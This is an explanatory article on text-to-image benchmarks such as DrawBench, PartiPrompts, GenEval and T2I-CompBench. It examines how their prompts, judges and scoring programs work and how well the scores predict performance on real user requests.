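# Single-Skill Prompt Benchmarks for Text-to-Image Models and How Well They Stand In for Real User Requests

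## How a text-to-image benchmark produces a score

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. OpenAI's DALL-E, Stable Diffusion, and Google's Imagen and Parti are among the best-known early examples. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, by Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, reports that Midjourney, another such service, had more than 16 million active users by July 2023.

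*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes Imagen, a diffusion model with a typical design. Imagen starts from random noise. A neural network uses a numerical form of the prompt to estimate the finished picture, the program removes a little of the noise accordingly, and the cycle repeats until a picture remains. Two more networks then enlarge it from 64 by 64 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes Parti, which works more like a language model. It builds an image as a sequence of 1,024 visual fragments from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192, predicting each one from the prompt and the fragments before it. Both designs involve chance, so the same prompt can give a different picture each time, and a single good picture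 is weak evidence about the model.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standardized suite of datasets, tasks and success metrics. For text-to-image models, the dataset is usually just a list of prompts, the same for every model.

### Four steps

An evaluator chooses the prompts, runs each model on them, collects judgments of the images, and combines the judgments into a score. Lee and colleagues, who compared 26 models, divide the work similarly but also name the "aspect", which is what the evaluator wants to find out.

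The prompt "Three cats and one dog sitting on the grass" comes from DrawBench, the list of about 200 prompts that Saharia and colleagues published with Imagen. They filed it under Counting, one of eleven categories, so it is supposed to test only whether a model can produce a specified number of objects. But the prompt contains six atoms, where an atom is one object, attribute, count or relation that a prompt requires. These are the cats, the dog, the grass, the number of cats, the number of dogs, and the animals sitting on the grass. Only two of the six are counts. If a model draws the right number of each animal but shows them standing, raters may mark the image down, and the lower rating will be recorded under Counting.

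Next, each model generates images. For DrawBench, every model makes eight per prompt, and all of them are used without selecting the best. Yu and colleagues tested Parti on their own list of more than 1,600 prompts, PartiPrompts, by generating sixteen images per prompt and using a separate program to rank them by how well they matched the prompt. Both practices are defensible, but eight random images show what a user gets on an ordinary try, while the best of sixteen shows what a user gets with a good automatic filter. The same model can also score differently depending on its settings. Diffusion models, for example, have a "guidance weight" that controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, and Saharia and colleagues found that raising it improves the match to the prompt but makes the images less realistic.

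Then come the judges. A DrawBench rater sees two sets of eight pictures, one from each of two models, and answers two questions: which set is of higher quality, and which better represents the caption. The rater can choose either set or declare indifference. Twenty-five raters did this for each category, 275 in all, and Saharia and colleagues did not screen out unreliable ones, partly because they thought the task straightforward. Nobody has to count the cats. The rater forms an overall impression of sixteen pictures and votes. (Many later benchmarks hand this step to a VQA model, a program that answers questions about an image.)

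Suppose model A gets the three cats and the dog right in two of its eight pictures and model B never does. A careful rater votes for A, and would do the same if A had been right all eight times.

The last step turns votes into a number. DrawBench reports preference rates, which are the percentages of votes for one model, for the other, and for neither, pooled over raters and categories. Yu and colleagues instead had five annotators judge each pair of images, and a model won the prompt if it got at least three votes. Raters clearly preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 on the match to the prompt in seven of DrawBench's eleven categories, but the pooled figure doesn't show which seven. Preference rates also only compare one model with another, so they don't show whether either can draw three objects when asked to.

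Raters can also score images on an absolute scale. In another test, Saharia and colleagues asked raters whether a caption accurately described an image, and scored "yes" as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0. Many people would probably answer "somewhat" for a picture with four cats and one dog, but whether it deserves 50 depends on what the picture is for.

### Quality and alignment

DrawBench has two questions because an image can succeed in one way and fail in the other. Alignment is how well an image matches its prompt. Quality is how good it looks, which has often meant how much it looks like a photograph, as in Lee and colleagues' definition. If the prompt is for three cats and a dog on a lawn, a flawless photograph of two cats and a dog has high quality but fails on alignment, while a clumsy drawing of the requested scene matches the prompt but has low quality.

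For each of 1,000 ordinary photo captions, Yu and colleagues searched about four billion training images for the best match and compared it with an image generated by Parti. Annotators slightly favored the retrieved images for realism (54.8% of cases) but the generated images for matching the caption (55.2%).

Image quality also has more than one part. Lee and colleagues separate realism from aesthetics, and found that models with high aesthetic ratings, such as Openjourney, tended to score lower on photorealism. Users seem to value beauty for its own sake. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which people typed their own prompts and chose between two images, then trained a scoring program on more than half a million of those choices. The program often ranked the prettier image above the one that CLIP, a standard automatic measure of alignment,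 ranked first, even though the prettier image was sometimes less faithful to the prompt. An alignment score alone therefore leaves out aesthetics, which users pay attention to.

### MS-COCO captions, FID and CLIP score

Before 2022, the standard test prompts were captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs, rather than requests for images. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers gathered photos from Flickr by searching for pairs of 80 object categories and various scene types, then paid online workers to write five captions per photo. Workers had to describe the important parts of the scene, skip unimportant details, avoid proper names and use at least eight words. A typical caption is "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building." Yu and colleagues count an average of 10.5 words per caption. Evaluators gave image models these captions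 and looked at the resulting images.

Two automatic measures went with the captions, FID for realism and CLIP score for alignment.

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, researchers run a set of generated images and a set of real ones through an image-recognition network, fit a multivariate bell curve to the network's outputs for each set, and measure the distance between the two curves. A lower FID means the generated set as a whole looks more like the real one.

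CLIP score relies on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned web images to give matching images and texts similar lists of numbers. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) takes the cosine of the angle between the image's list and the text's list, sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by 2.5. A higher score means a closer match.

FID does not measure whether an image matches its prompt. A model that drew four dogs whenever someone asked for three cats and a dog would lose little, provided its pictures as a group resembled the photographs. FID may not track human opinion of realism either. On 100 MS-COCO captions, Kirstain and colleagues found that people ranked nine models almost in the opposite order from FID, with a correlation of −0.900. *SDXL* (2023) reports that the newest of three Stable Diffusion versions had the worst FID on MS-COCO, contrary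 to the judgment of human evaluators.

Lee and colleagues, however, reported a correlation of 0.59 between FID and human ratings of photorealism. Their 26 models included some quite weak ones, so FID may separate bad generators from decent ones but become unreliable among good ones. Prompt difficulty may also matter. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) put the images people had preferred in one pool and the images they had rejected in another. FID was better for the preferred pool on MS-COCO captions, but on a set of longer descriptions it was better for the rejected pool in two of three comparisons.

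CLIP score, which Hessel and colleagues designed to grade captions for existing photos, has a different weakness. It usually detects wrong objects. When one noun in a caption had been swapped, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", it gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. But CLIP is bad at counting, as Saharia and colleagues point out. For the cats and the dog, it would probably detect a missing dog but miss a fourth cat. In Lee and colleagues' study, its correlation with human alignment ratings was only 0.42.

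MS-COCO's captions had become too easy, and better measures would not have fixed that. When Saharia and colleagues had people rate alignment on the 100-point scale, Imagen's pictures scored 91.4 and the original photographs 91.9. A model can't score much higher than the photo the caption describes, so the benchmark was saturated. Imagen still struggled with DrawBench prompts such as "A horse riding an astronaut."

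Saharia and colleagues also argue that MS-COCO hides differences between models. Two versions of Imagen that used different text encoders to process the prompt scored about the same on MS-COCO, yet raters preferred one of them in all eleven DrawBench categories. This is decent evidence, but the two comparisons differed in more than their prompts. The MS-COCO comparison used FID and CLIP score on models with 300 million parameters, while the DrawBench comparison used human raters on models with a billion, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the prompts.

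Yu and colleagues objected to the subject matter of photo captions, which describe everyday scenes, while much of the appeal of these models lies in pictures of things that no one could photograph. Localized Narratives, another set they used, has longer descriptions, averaging 42.1 words, but covers the same kind of photograph. They also compared Parti with an image search. On MS-COCO captions the search did nearly as well as Parti, so someone with those requests could have managed with a search engine. On PartiPrompts, annotators found Parti's image a better match than the search result 75.9% of the time.

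### A score as a proxy

People choosing an image model rarely need a picture of three cats and a dog on the grass, so a benchmark score on such prompts helps them only as a proxy for how well the model will handle their own requests, which is harder to measure. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* places the value of benchmarks in this use as proxies, and gives the example of ImageNet, a photo-classification test that mattered far beyond the categories in it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) borrows a term from educational and psychological testing, predictive validity, for the extent to which a score predicts performance in real use. For a buyer, the question is whether the model with the higher score will also do better on the buyer's own requests, and the answer can differ from one buyer to the next. DrawBench's Counting category, for example, should matter a great deal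 to someone who illustrates counting books for children, while someone who makes moody album covers should probably ignore it.

A benchmark can also become a worse proxy over time. Saharia and colleagues released all their prompts in 2022, so developers have had years to train on them, deliberately or not. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) claims that leading systems such as Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 are now limited less by alignment than by faithfulness to physical, cultural and factual reality. That paper introduces a benchmark built around this problem, so its claim deserves some skepticism. But if it is even half right, a prompt about cats and dogs is less informative to a buyer now than it was in 2022.

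The prediction can fail at the prompts, at the judging or at the combining.

The prompts may differ from what people ask for, and it isn't obvious how. Yu and colleagues guessed that many users, perhaps most, would write prompts quite a bit simpler than the elaborate ones in their own showcase. Kirstain and colleagues stress instead that users want fiction, which photo captions cannot provide.

A judge's preferences may differ from the user's. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to guess which of two images the writer of a prompt had preferred. They scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. They could read the prompt but did not know what its writer had in mind. Checking the number of cats in an image avoids some of this problem because the right answer is in the prompt, but a benchmark made only of checkable prompts leaves out most of what a person might like or dislike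 about a picture.

Combining judgments into one score can mislead even if every judgment is right. Lee and colleagues found no model that led on all twelve of their aspects, so any overall ranking depends on how much weight each aspect gets, and a user's weights may be quite different. The score also depends on whether it counts atoms or whole prompts. Suppose a model gets each atom right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Its atom-level score, the share of atoms that come out right, is 90%. Its prompt-level score on the cats and the dog, the share of pictures in which all six atoms are right, is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so a user who needs the whole picture right will discard nearly half of what the model produces.

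## The prompts in DrawBench and PartiPrompts

About half of DrawBench's prompts resemble the one about three cats and a dog. The other half includes dictionary definitions, jokes from Reddit and a misspelling of "refrigerator". PartiPrompts is even more varied. The description "short and single-skill" is only partly accurate for both lists.

### DrawBench's eleven categories

The published DrawBench list has 200 prompts, which Saharia and colleagues sorted into the eleven categories below. The examples are theirs. The word counts treat a hyphenated word as one word.

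| Category | What it tests, or where the prompts came from | Example | Prompts | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | Objects in specified colors | "A blue colored dog." | 25 | 5.3 |
| Conflicting | Unlikely interactions between objects | "A panda making latte art." | 10 | 4.6 |
| Counting | A specified number of objects | "Five cars on the street." | 19 | 6.9 |
| DALL-E | Hard prompts from OpenAI's paper on the first DALL-E | "A cross-section view of a brain." | 20 | 15.7 |
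| Description | Long, complex descriptions of objects | "A mechanical or electrical device for measuring time." | 20 | 23.8 |
| Marcus et al. | Hard prompts from an analysis of DALL-E 2 by Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson | "A pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring." | 10 | 21.2 |
| Misspellings | Misspelled prompts | "Tcennis rpacket." | 10 | 17.5 |
| Positional | Objects in specified positions | "A car on the left of a bus." | 20 | 7.5 |
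| Rare Words | Words that few people know | "Artophagous." | 7 | 1.0 |
| Reddit | Hard prompts from DALL-E 2 users on Reddit | "A medieval painting of the wifi not working." | 38 | 13.3 |
| Text | Quoted words inside the picture | "A sign that says 'Text to Image'." | 21 | 9.0 |

The DrawBench categories Colors, Conflicting, Counting, Positional, Rare Words and Text are loosely named after skills. They hold 102 prompts, which average 6.4 words and are at most 14 words long. DALL-E, Marcus et al. and Reddit are named after sources and hold 68 prompts. Description and Misspellings, which hold 30 prompts between them, are closer to skills, though unusual ones.

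DrawBench's skill categories seem to follow templates. Counting has one to five cars on a street, one to five dogs on a street, and every combination of one to three cats with one to three dogs on the grass. No prompt has more than five of any object, and "One car on the street" hardly tests counting. Positional has five prompts for each of four relations (on top of, underneath, left of, right of), and many pair things that rarely appear together, as in "A zebra underneath a broccoli." Text combines seven phrases, including "Deep Learning", "Google Brain Toronto" and "NeurIPS" (a machine-learning conference), with three settings (a storefront, a sign, and fireworks over New York). Because the 21 Text prompts are three scenes with different lettering, good results on them are weaker evidence than good results on 21 unrelated prompts would be.

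Ten of the Colors prompts form five pairs with the colors swapped, such as "A red car and a white sheep" and "A white car and a red sheep." Red cars and white sheep are common in photographs, so a model could get the first prompt right without connecting each color to its noun. It is much less likely to get the second right that way.

The source categories cause more trouble for anyone who wants a score per skill. "A small blue book sitting on a large red book" requires two colors, two sizes and a position, but it is in the DALL-E category. If a model puts the red book on top, the error lowers its score in that category but not in Positional. To measure how well a model handles spatial relations, an evaluator would have to pick the relevant prompts out of several categories by hand.

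The sorting is a bit arbitrary even among the skill categories. "A blue colored dog" is in Colors, while "A blue coloured pizza" is in Conflicting. Both prompts require a familiar object in a color it never has, so it's hard to see why they should count toward different skills.

DrawBench's Rare Words category is hard to grade because four of its seven prompts are adjectives, such as "Matutinal" ("of the morning") and "Artophagous" ("bread-eating"). Many pictures would suit "Matutinal", so a rater would struggle to say which ones were wrong. "Octothorpe" is easier to judge because it names a specific symbol, the # sign. The category is also so small that, if every prompt counts equally in the pooled result, the Reddit category has more than five times its weight. That difference probably reflects how many good Reddit prompts the team found more than any view about which category matters more.

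Five of the ten Misspellings prompts are garbled names of ordinary objects, such as "Pafrking metr." The other five are garbled copies of Description prompts, which define a boat, a cat, a pair of scissors, a dog and a piano. A model can fail on these five because it can't handle the misspellings or because it couldn't have identified the object even from the clean definition. A single Misspellings score mixes the two causes, but an evaluator could separate them by comparing results on each garbled prompt with results on its correctly spelled version.

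### Two labels for each PartiPrompts prompt

Yu and colleagues developed PartiPrompts at about the same time, and wrote that DrawBench's eleven labels mix subject matter with difficulty. Their list is about eight times as long and labels the two separately. Each prompt has one of twelve content categories: Abstract, Animals, Artifacts, Arts, Food & Beverage, Illustrations, Indoor Scenes, Outdoor Scenes, People, Produce & Plants, Vehicles, and World Knowledge. Each also has one of eleven challenge labels, which describe what makes it hard. For example, "a peaceful lakeside landscape with migrating herd of sauropods" is an Outdoor Scene whose challenge is Imagination. The team wrote most of the prompts and took about 7% from earlier papers.

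The team acknowledges that they could have given each prompt several labels of each type, but they chose a single primary category and a single primary challenge to keep the analysis simple. That is a sensible goal. Each prompt counts once under each type of label, so the groups add up to the whole list, and two bar charts can show the results.

Many prompts fit two or three categories, so the team needed tie-breaking rules. Prompts with a proper noun usually go into World Knowledge, so "a painting of street in Paris" goes there and not into Arts. Categories with few prompts take priority over those with many, which is why a raccoon in formal clothes, painted in the style of Van Gogh, belongs to Arts and not to Animals. People takes priority over every other category. For example, "a team playing baseball at the beach" is a People prompt. The team chose this last rule to help later researchers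 on fairness and bias, who would need to separate prompts that involve people from those that don't.

The Animals score covers only animal prompts without people, and mostly without famous painters or landmarks. The category rules also leave room for inconsistency. For example, "A shiny VW van parked on grass" is in World Knowledge, while "a Harley-Davidson motorcycle with a flame decal" is in Vehicles. This matters little for the overall score, but it is a reason to be careful with small differences between categories, particularly since Abstract has only 46 prompts.

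Yu and colleagues also group the challenge labels into three levels of difficulty. Standard covers Basic and Simple Detail, which make up about a third of the prompts. Intermediate covers Fine-grained Detail and Style & Format, which make up roughly another third. Challenging covers the other seven labels, including Imagination, Quantity, Perspective, Complex, Writing & Symbols, and Linguistic Structures.

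A prompt's band depends on its label, not on how often models fail on it. "Infinity" is labelled Basic, which puts it in the Standard band, although Yu and colleagues present it as one of several short prompts that can be quite challenging. "A subway train with no cows in it" is in the Challenging band because it contains a negation, yet a model that ignored everything after "train" would probably pass. The same band includes "The old man the boat", which readers stumble over because "man" is the verb. Few people would type such a sentence into an image generator, and it seems fair to read the Linguistic Structures prompts as a test of the model's text processing.

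### Counting the atoms

The prompt "a rabbit" is labeled Basic. Its only element is a rabbit, and any recognizable rabbit satisfies it, so in this case an evaluator can learn nearly everything about the prompt from that one label.

"7 dogs sitting around a poker table, two of which are turning away" is labeled Animals and Quantity. It has about six atoms: the dogs, the poker table, the number seven, the sitting around the table, the turning away, and the number two. Only the two numbers are quantities. As with the cats and the dog, a picture can have both counts right and still lose under Quantity, for instance because the dogs are standing around a dining table.

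PartiPrompts also contains a shorter version, "7 dogs sitting around a poker table", with the same two labels and only four atoms. Comparing the two prompts would be a small experiment on what happens when a prompt adds a requirement. An evaluator who looked only at the labels would not notice the difference, since both prompts fall into the same group.

At the other extreme is the 67-word description of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, whose challenge label is Complex. A reasonable count finds 32 atoms:

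- nine objects: the sky, moon, stars, swirls, village, cypress tree, branches, church spire and hills;
- sixteen attributes of those objects, such as the moon's being fuzzy, bright, yellow and a crescent;
- six positions and relations, such as the moon at the top and the village on the right;
- the medium, oil on canvas.

Someone else might count 30 or 35, depending on whether they treat "shining" and "bright" as different. Other phrases, such as the village sitting "quietly", are impossible to check.

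Complex is an accurate label for this prompt, but it doesn't identify the abilities the prompt requires, which include most of the skills in both benchmarks except counting and lettering. The label also covers a wide range of prompts. Another Complex prompt describes the Sydney Opera House with the Eiffel Tower on its right and Mount Everest above, which is three objects and two relations, or five atoms. The prompt for dogs at a poker table has six atoms but is labeled Quantity. A model could do quite well on one Complex prompt and badly on the next for largely unrelated reasons.

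PartiPrompts includes the painting a second time, as the three-word prompt "The Starry Night", and there the label is Basic. The ideal picture for the two prompts is nearly the same. What differs is whether the model can rely on the name of a very famous painting or has to build the scene from a description. (Even the long version may be easier than 32 atoms suggest, since a model that has seen the painting many times could recognize the description and reproduce it from memory.)

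### How short the prompts are

DrawBench prompts average 11.7 words, with a median of nine, and about three in five have ten words or fewer. They are only slightly longer than the MS-COCO photo captions that DrawBench was supposed to improve on, which average 10.5 words. They are much shorter than user prompts in three collections for which *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) reports averages of 18 to 30 words.

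The number of long prompts in DrawBench depends on the threshold. *FullFlow* (2026), a paper on text-to-image models that can also generate text from images, sorts MS-COCO captions by length and counts those with 18 or more words as long. By that standard, 33 of the 200 DrawBench prompts are long. *OneIG-Bench* (2025), a newer benchmark, counts prompts under 30 words as short and those over 60 as long, partly because CLIP and some other text encoders accept at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 60 words. By that standard, 186 DrawBench prompts are short, 14 are medium and none is long, since the longest has 51 words.

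That 51-word prompt defines a pair of scissors without using the word "scissors", and it is typical of DrawBench's longest prompts. Of the 14 prompts with at least 30 words, eight are definitions of a single thing, five of them in Description and three in garbled form in Misspellings. Saharia and colleagues introduce Description as a test of "complex and long text prompts". Their two examples have only twelve and eight words, but the category's prompts are generally longer than that. A correct image for the scissors prompt may contain one object on a plain background, so the difficulty lies in working out what the object is, not in depicting a detailed scene. Users who write fifty-word prompts are unlikely to avoid naming the object they want.

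Only the other six really combine many elements. Three describe stacks of colored plates, cubes or books. The other three describe a donkey and an octopus with a rope, an IT worker tangled in cables like the sculpture of Laocoön, and a Pomeranian dressed as a 1980s wrestler. The Pomeranian prompt has about ten atoms, including two colors of face paint, green tights and orange boots. These six are DrawBench's richest long prompts, and they all come from the DALL-E, Marcus et al. and Reddit categories, whose names don't indicate a skill.

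The Reddit prompts are also the closest DrawBench comes to real user requests. People wrote them for an actual image generator, and some include stylistic instructions that the grid-like categories lack, such as "studio lighting" or "digital art". The sample is still skewed, because Saharia and colleagues picked challenging prompts and people presumably post their funnier and stranger ideas on Reddit rather than ordinary requests such as birthday cards.

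Most prompts in PartiPrompts are short too. The first hundred in the published file, all labeled Basic, average two words, and the shortest is "0". A later run of 97 Fine-grained Detail prompts ranges from four to fourteen words. The longest prompt in the file has 389 characters, about the length of the *Starry Night* description, so few others can be longer than 60 words.

Not all the exceptions are labeled Complex. One 36-word prompt, labeled Imagination, combines a rusty spaceship, a city with skyscrapers, a mountain, an ocean, a dark moon and an anime style. The Complex results therefore leave out some of the prompts that test how a model handles crowded scenes.

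"Short" therefore describes both lists fairly well, with some exceptions. "Single-skill" describes the labels much better than the prompts. It fits "A red colored dog" and "a rabbit", but it only partly fits the prompt about dogs at a poker table and doesn't fit the Pomeranian prompt.

### What the lists were for, and who still uses them

Saharia and colleagues designed DrawBench to separate models better than MS-COCO captions did. They intended its categories to test separate abilities, and its more creative prompts to push models toward implausible scenes far outside their training data. They wanted a comprehensive list but limited it to 200 prompts because people had to rate the results. At sixteen images per prompt, that still meant 3,200 images for each pair of models. They also described end-user applications as largely out of scope.

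Yu and colleagues also tested their model's limits when writing the elaborate prompts in their showcase. In a process they call "growing the cherry tree", they wrote a prompt, looked at the pictures, changed the prompt, and repeated this until the model failed or produced a beautiful image. They expected designers and artists to push models in the same way, but they did it themselves to find breaking points and decide what to work on next. They hoped others would build harder benchmarks as models improved.

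Neither team tried to sample what users ask for, so it is a little unfair to criticize DrawBench for having few prompts that resemble a customer's. The criticism applies better to anyone who uses results on these prompt lists to predict user satisfaction.

Researchers were still using both lists in 2026. In *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a training method for diffusion models that need only a few denoising steps, using DrawBench, PartiPrompts and two newer benchmarks, GenEval2 and TIIF-Bench. They mainly needed to know whether their method beat an existing one applied to the same underlying models. An old fixed list works well enough for that, because both versions get the same prompts and the prompts need only be varied enough to reveal a difference. Such a list would not reveal a difference that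 appeared only on prompts longer or more crowded than most of those in DrawBench, which may be why it helps to add newer benchmarks.

*FullFlow* instead uses DrawBench-upsampled, a version of the list with longer prompts. Its test suite has 1,900 prompts before deduplication: 900 MS-COCO captions, 800 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a later benchmark, and 200 dense, long prompts from DrawBench-upsampled. The stated aim is to come closer to open-ended use, where prompts vary in length, complexity and amount of description. The sampling still spreads the 200 prompts across DrawBench's categories where possible. However, once "A red colored dog" is expanded into a dense paragraph, its category, Colors, describes only a small part of what the prompt requires.

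## Skill tests built from templates in GenEval and T2I-CompBench

DrawBench relies on human raters to judge whatever its prompts ask for. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) instead limits its prompts to what image-recognition programs could already check. Testing a new model costs little because nobody has to look at the pictures, and GenEval became one of the most widely reported benchmarks. The papers that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, BAGEL and Qwen-Image all used it.

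### GenEval's prompts

GenEval has 553 prompts in six categories. Each category has its own sentence template, which a program fills in at random. The objects are the 80 types labeled in COCO, the photo collection that the MS-COCO captions describe, because the best object detectors (programs that locate things in a picture) were trained on those photos. The prompts use eleven colors and four positions, and the counting prompts specify at most four objects.

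| Category | Example | Prompts | Atoms | IF-XL's score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | "a photo of a backpack" | 80 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Two object | "a photo of a baseball bat and a fork" | 99 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Counting | "a photo of three apples" | 80 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Colors | "a photo of a blue carrot" | 94 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Position | "a photo of a toothbrush below a pizza" | 100 | 3 | 0.13 |
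| Attribute binding | "a photo of an orange donut and a yellow stop sign" | 100 | 4 | 0.35 |

IF-XL, an open model from DeepFloyd, had the highest overall score, 0.61, of the models that Ghosh and colleagues tested. That score is the plain average of the last column.

The labels fit these prompts much better than they fit DrawBench's. "Three cats and one dog sitting on the grass" could not appear under Counting, because the template allows only one kind of object and no activity. The categories still overlap a little. A model can't put a toothbrush below a pizza unless it draws both, so some Position failures are due to missing objects. But SD-XL, a version of Stable Diffusion, drew both objects in 74% of its Two object images and got only 15% of its Position images right, so missing objects can't explain all the Position failures.

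The program also records why each image failed, unlike a DrawBench vote. Ghosh and colleagues used these records to find that IF-XL tended to put the first-named object on the left regardless of the position specified in the prompt, and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 was especially prone to swapping the colors of two objects.

### How the program marks an image

One GenEval prompt is "a photo of a white toilet and a red apple". To check the image, GenEval runs a detector called Mask2Former, which returns a box, an outline and a confidence value for each object it finds. GenEval ignores any object with a confidence below 0.3. If no toilet or no apple remains, the image fails.

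Next the program checks the colors. It crops the image to the apple's box, paints everything outside the apple's outline gray, and passes the crop to CLIP, the network behind CLIP score. CLIP compares the crop with "a photo of a red apple", "a photo of a green apple" and so on for each color in a list, and the closest match becomes the apple's color. The program then does the same for the toilet. The image passes only if both colors match the prompt.

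For a counting prompt, the program compares the number of detected objects with the number in the prompt. It counts only detections with a confidence of at least 0.9, because the detector tends to report too many doubtful objects when an image contains several of a kind. For a position prompt, the program compares the centers of the two objects' bounding boxes, which must be a minimum distance apart for one object to count as "left of" or "above" the other.

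Each model makes four images per prompt. GenEval gives an image one point if everything is right and zero otherwise, so it reports a prompt-level score. It averages the points within each category, then averages the six categories with equal weight.

To check the program, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations on 1,200 images, taken equally from Stable Diffusion 2.1, IF-XL and a web image search engine. The program agreed with a human annotator 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, the program matched them 91% of the time. A CLIP score threshold reached 80% agreement overall but did 22 points worse than the program on counting.

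That was a good result for an automatic judge. Ghosh and colleagues also reported a warning sign, although they did not treat it as one. On the sampled images, people gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 0.57 and IF-XL a score of 0.72. The program's scores for the two models were 0.50 and 0.61. The program was therefore already scoring lower than people did, and the gap was wider for the better model.

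GenEval lists several kinds of image that its scoring program can misjudge. Objects with holes can mislead the color check, overlapping objects of the same kind can merge into one box, and clip art looks too little like the photos the detector was trained on. The program also cannot detect anything outside COCO's object types, so it can count people but not their fingers.

### T2I-CompBench

T2I-CompBench, also from 2023, is somewhat less tidy than GenEval but has a much larger vocabulary. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes an extended version with 8,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of eight groups. Three groups cover attributes (color, shape and texture). Three cover relations between objects: positions in the flat picture, positions in depth such as "in front of", and interactions such as wearing or watching. Another covers numbers from one to eight, and the last contains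 "complex" prompts that mix several of these requirements. The original version had 6,000 prompts and lacked the groups for depth and numbers.

Templates produced most of the attribute prompts, such as "a red flower and a yellow vase". A fifth are worded more freely, such as "a room with blue curtains and a yellow chair". ChatGPT wrote many of the prompts, which made the list easy to extend but let in some that are hard to grade. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) singles out one that begins "The rich, complex flavors of the aged wine tantalized the palate", for which it is hard to say what picture would be wrong.

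T2I-CompBench prompts are still short, averaging 9.6 words against 9.1 for PartiPrompts, according to Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *ELLA*. *A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) criticizes the original version because five of its six groups each test one kind of requirement and only the complex group mixes them. Even the complex prompts are simple compared with the *Starry Night* prompt. One of them, "a big, green apple and a tall, wooden table", has six atoms.

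The scoring program varies across the eight groups. For attributes, a VQA model answers a separate question about each object, and the score is the product of its probabilities of "yes". For positions and numbers, a detector finds the objects, much as in GenEval, but numbers can earn partial credit. If the prompt is "one pear and three knives" and the picture shows one pear and four knives, the image earns 0.25 for containing a pear, 0.25 for containing knives and 0.25 for the right number of pears, or 0.75 in all. An all-or-nothing rule like GenEval's would give it zero, so the two benchmarks' counting scores are not comparable.

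Huang and colleagues compared these automatic scores with human ratings of images from six systems, all built on early versions of Stable Diffusion. The rank correlation was 0.80 for color, 0.51 for two-dimensional spatial relationships, and 0.38 for shape. Differences in color scores are therefore more reliable than differences in shape scores.

T2I-CompBench splits each group of prompts into 700 for training and 300 for testing. This helps developers, but a model can then be trained on the format of the test. Huang and colleagues partly allowed for this by including, in the attribute tests, adjective-noun pairs that do not appear in the training prompts. Their fine-tuned model did slightly worse on those pairs.

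### The 2025 audit of GenEval

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues published an audit of GenEval. They generated one image per prompt with each of eight models released from 2022 to 2025, and asked people whether each image matched its prompt. They asked separately whether the objects were well formed, so that annotators would not mark a correct image as wrong because it was ugly.

They also ran six of the models on rewritten prompts, which a language model expands from the user's text before the image model receives them. For example, "A photo of two backpacks" becomes a paragraph about a black backpack and a navy one, side by side on a wooden floor in soft light. The annotators still compared the picture with the original short prompt.

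Three people judged each image in fourteen sets of 553, giving 23,226 annotations, and the majority decided each result. All three agreed on 85.1% of the images.

| Model | Program | People | Program, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| SD-XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
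| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

The program's scores and people's scores differ by about three points or less for the two oldest models, but by 17.7 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Without prompt rewriting, people ranked Gemini first, while the program ranked it third, behind Bagel, which people rated 5.4 points lower than Gemini.

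The table also shows that GenEval's prompts are saturated, a problem that a better scoring program would not solve. By human judgment, the last four models all score between 94.8 and 96.7 with rewritten prompts. That 1.9-point range is about ten images out of 553, a difference that chance alone can produce. Kamath and colleagues date the saturation to at least August 2024, when Flux.1-dev came out. The program's lower marks hid it, because a score of 82 seems to leave plenty of room for progress. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) puts recent models at about 0.90 on the program's own scale, so the room is shrinking there too.

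### Why the program fails correct pictures

Kamath and colleagues attribute these errors to the detector's training. In COCO, a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. When Bagel drew a dining table that looked different, the detector labeled it a bench and the image failed, while an older model's table passed. For "a toothbrush above a bus", Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush in the air over a bus, but the detector labeled it a bird. Toothbrushes in COCO are mostly in bathrooms or people's hands, and things in the sky are often birds. Newer image models learn from far more material, some of it synthetic, so their pictures look less and less like COCO's photos from the early 2010s.

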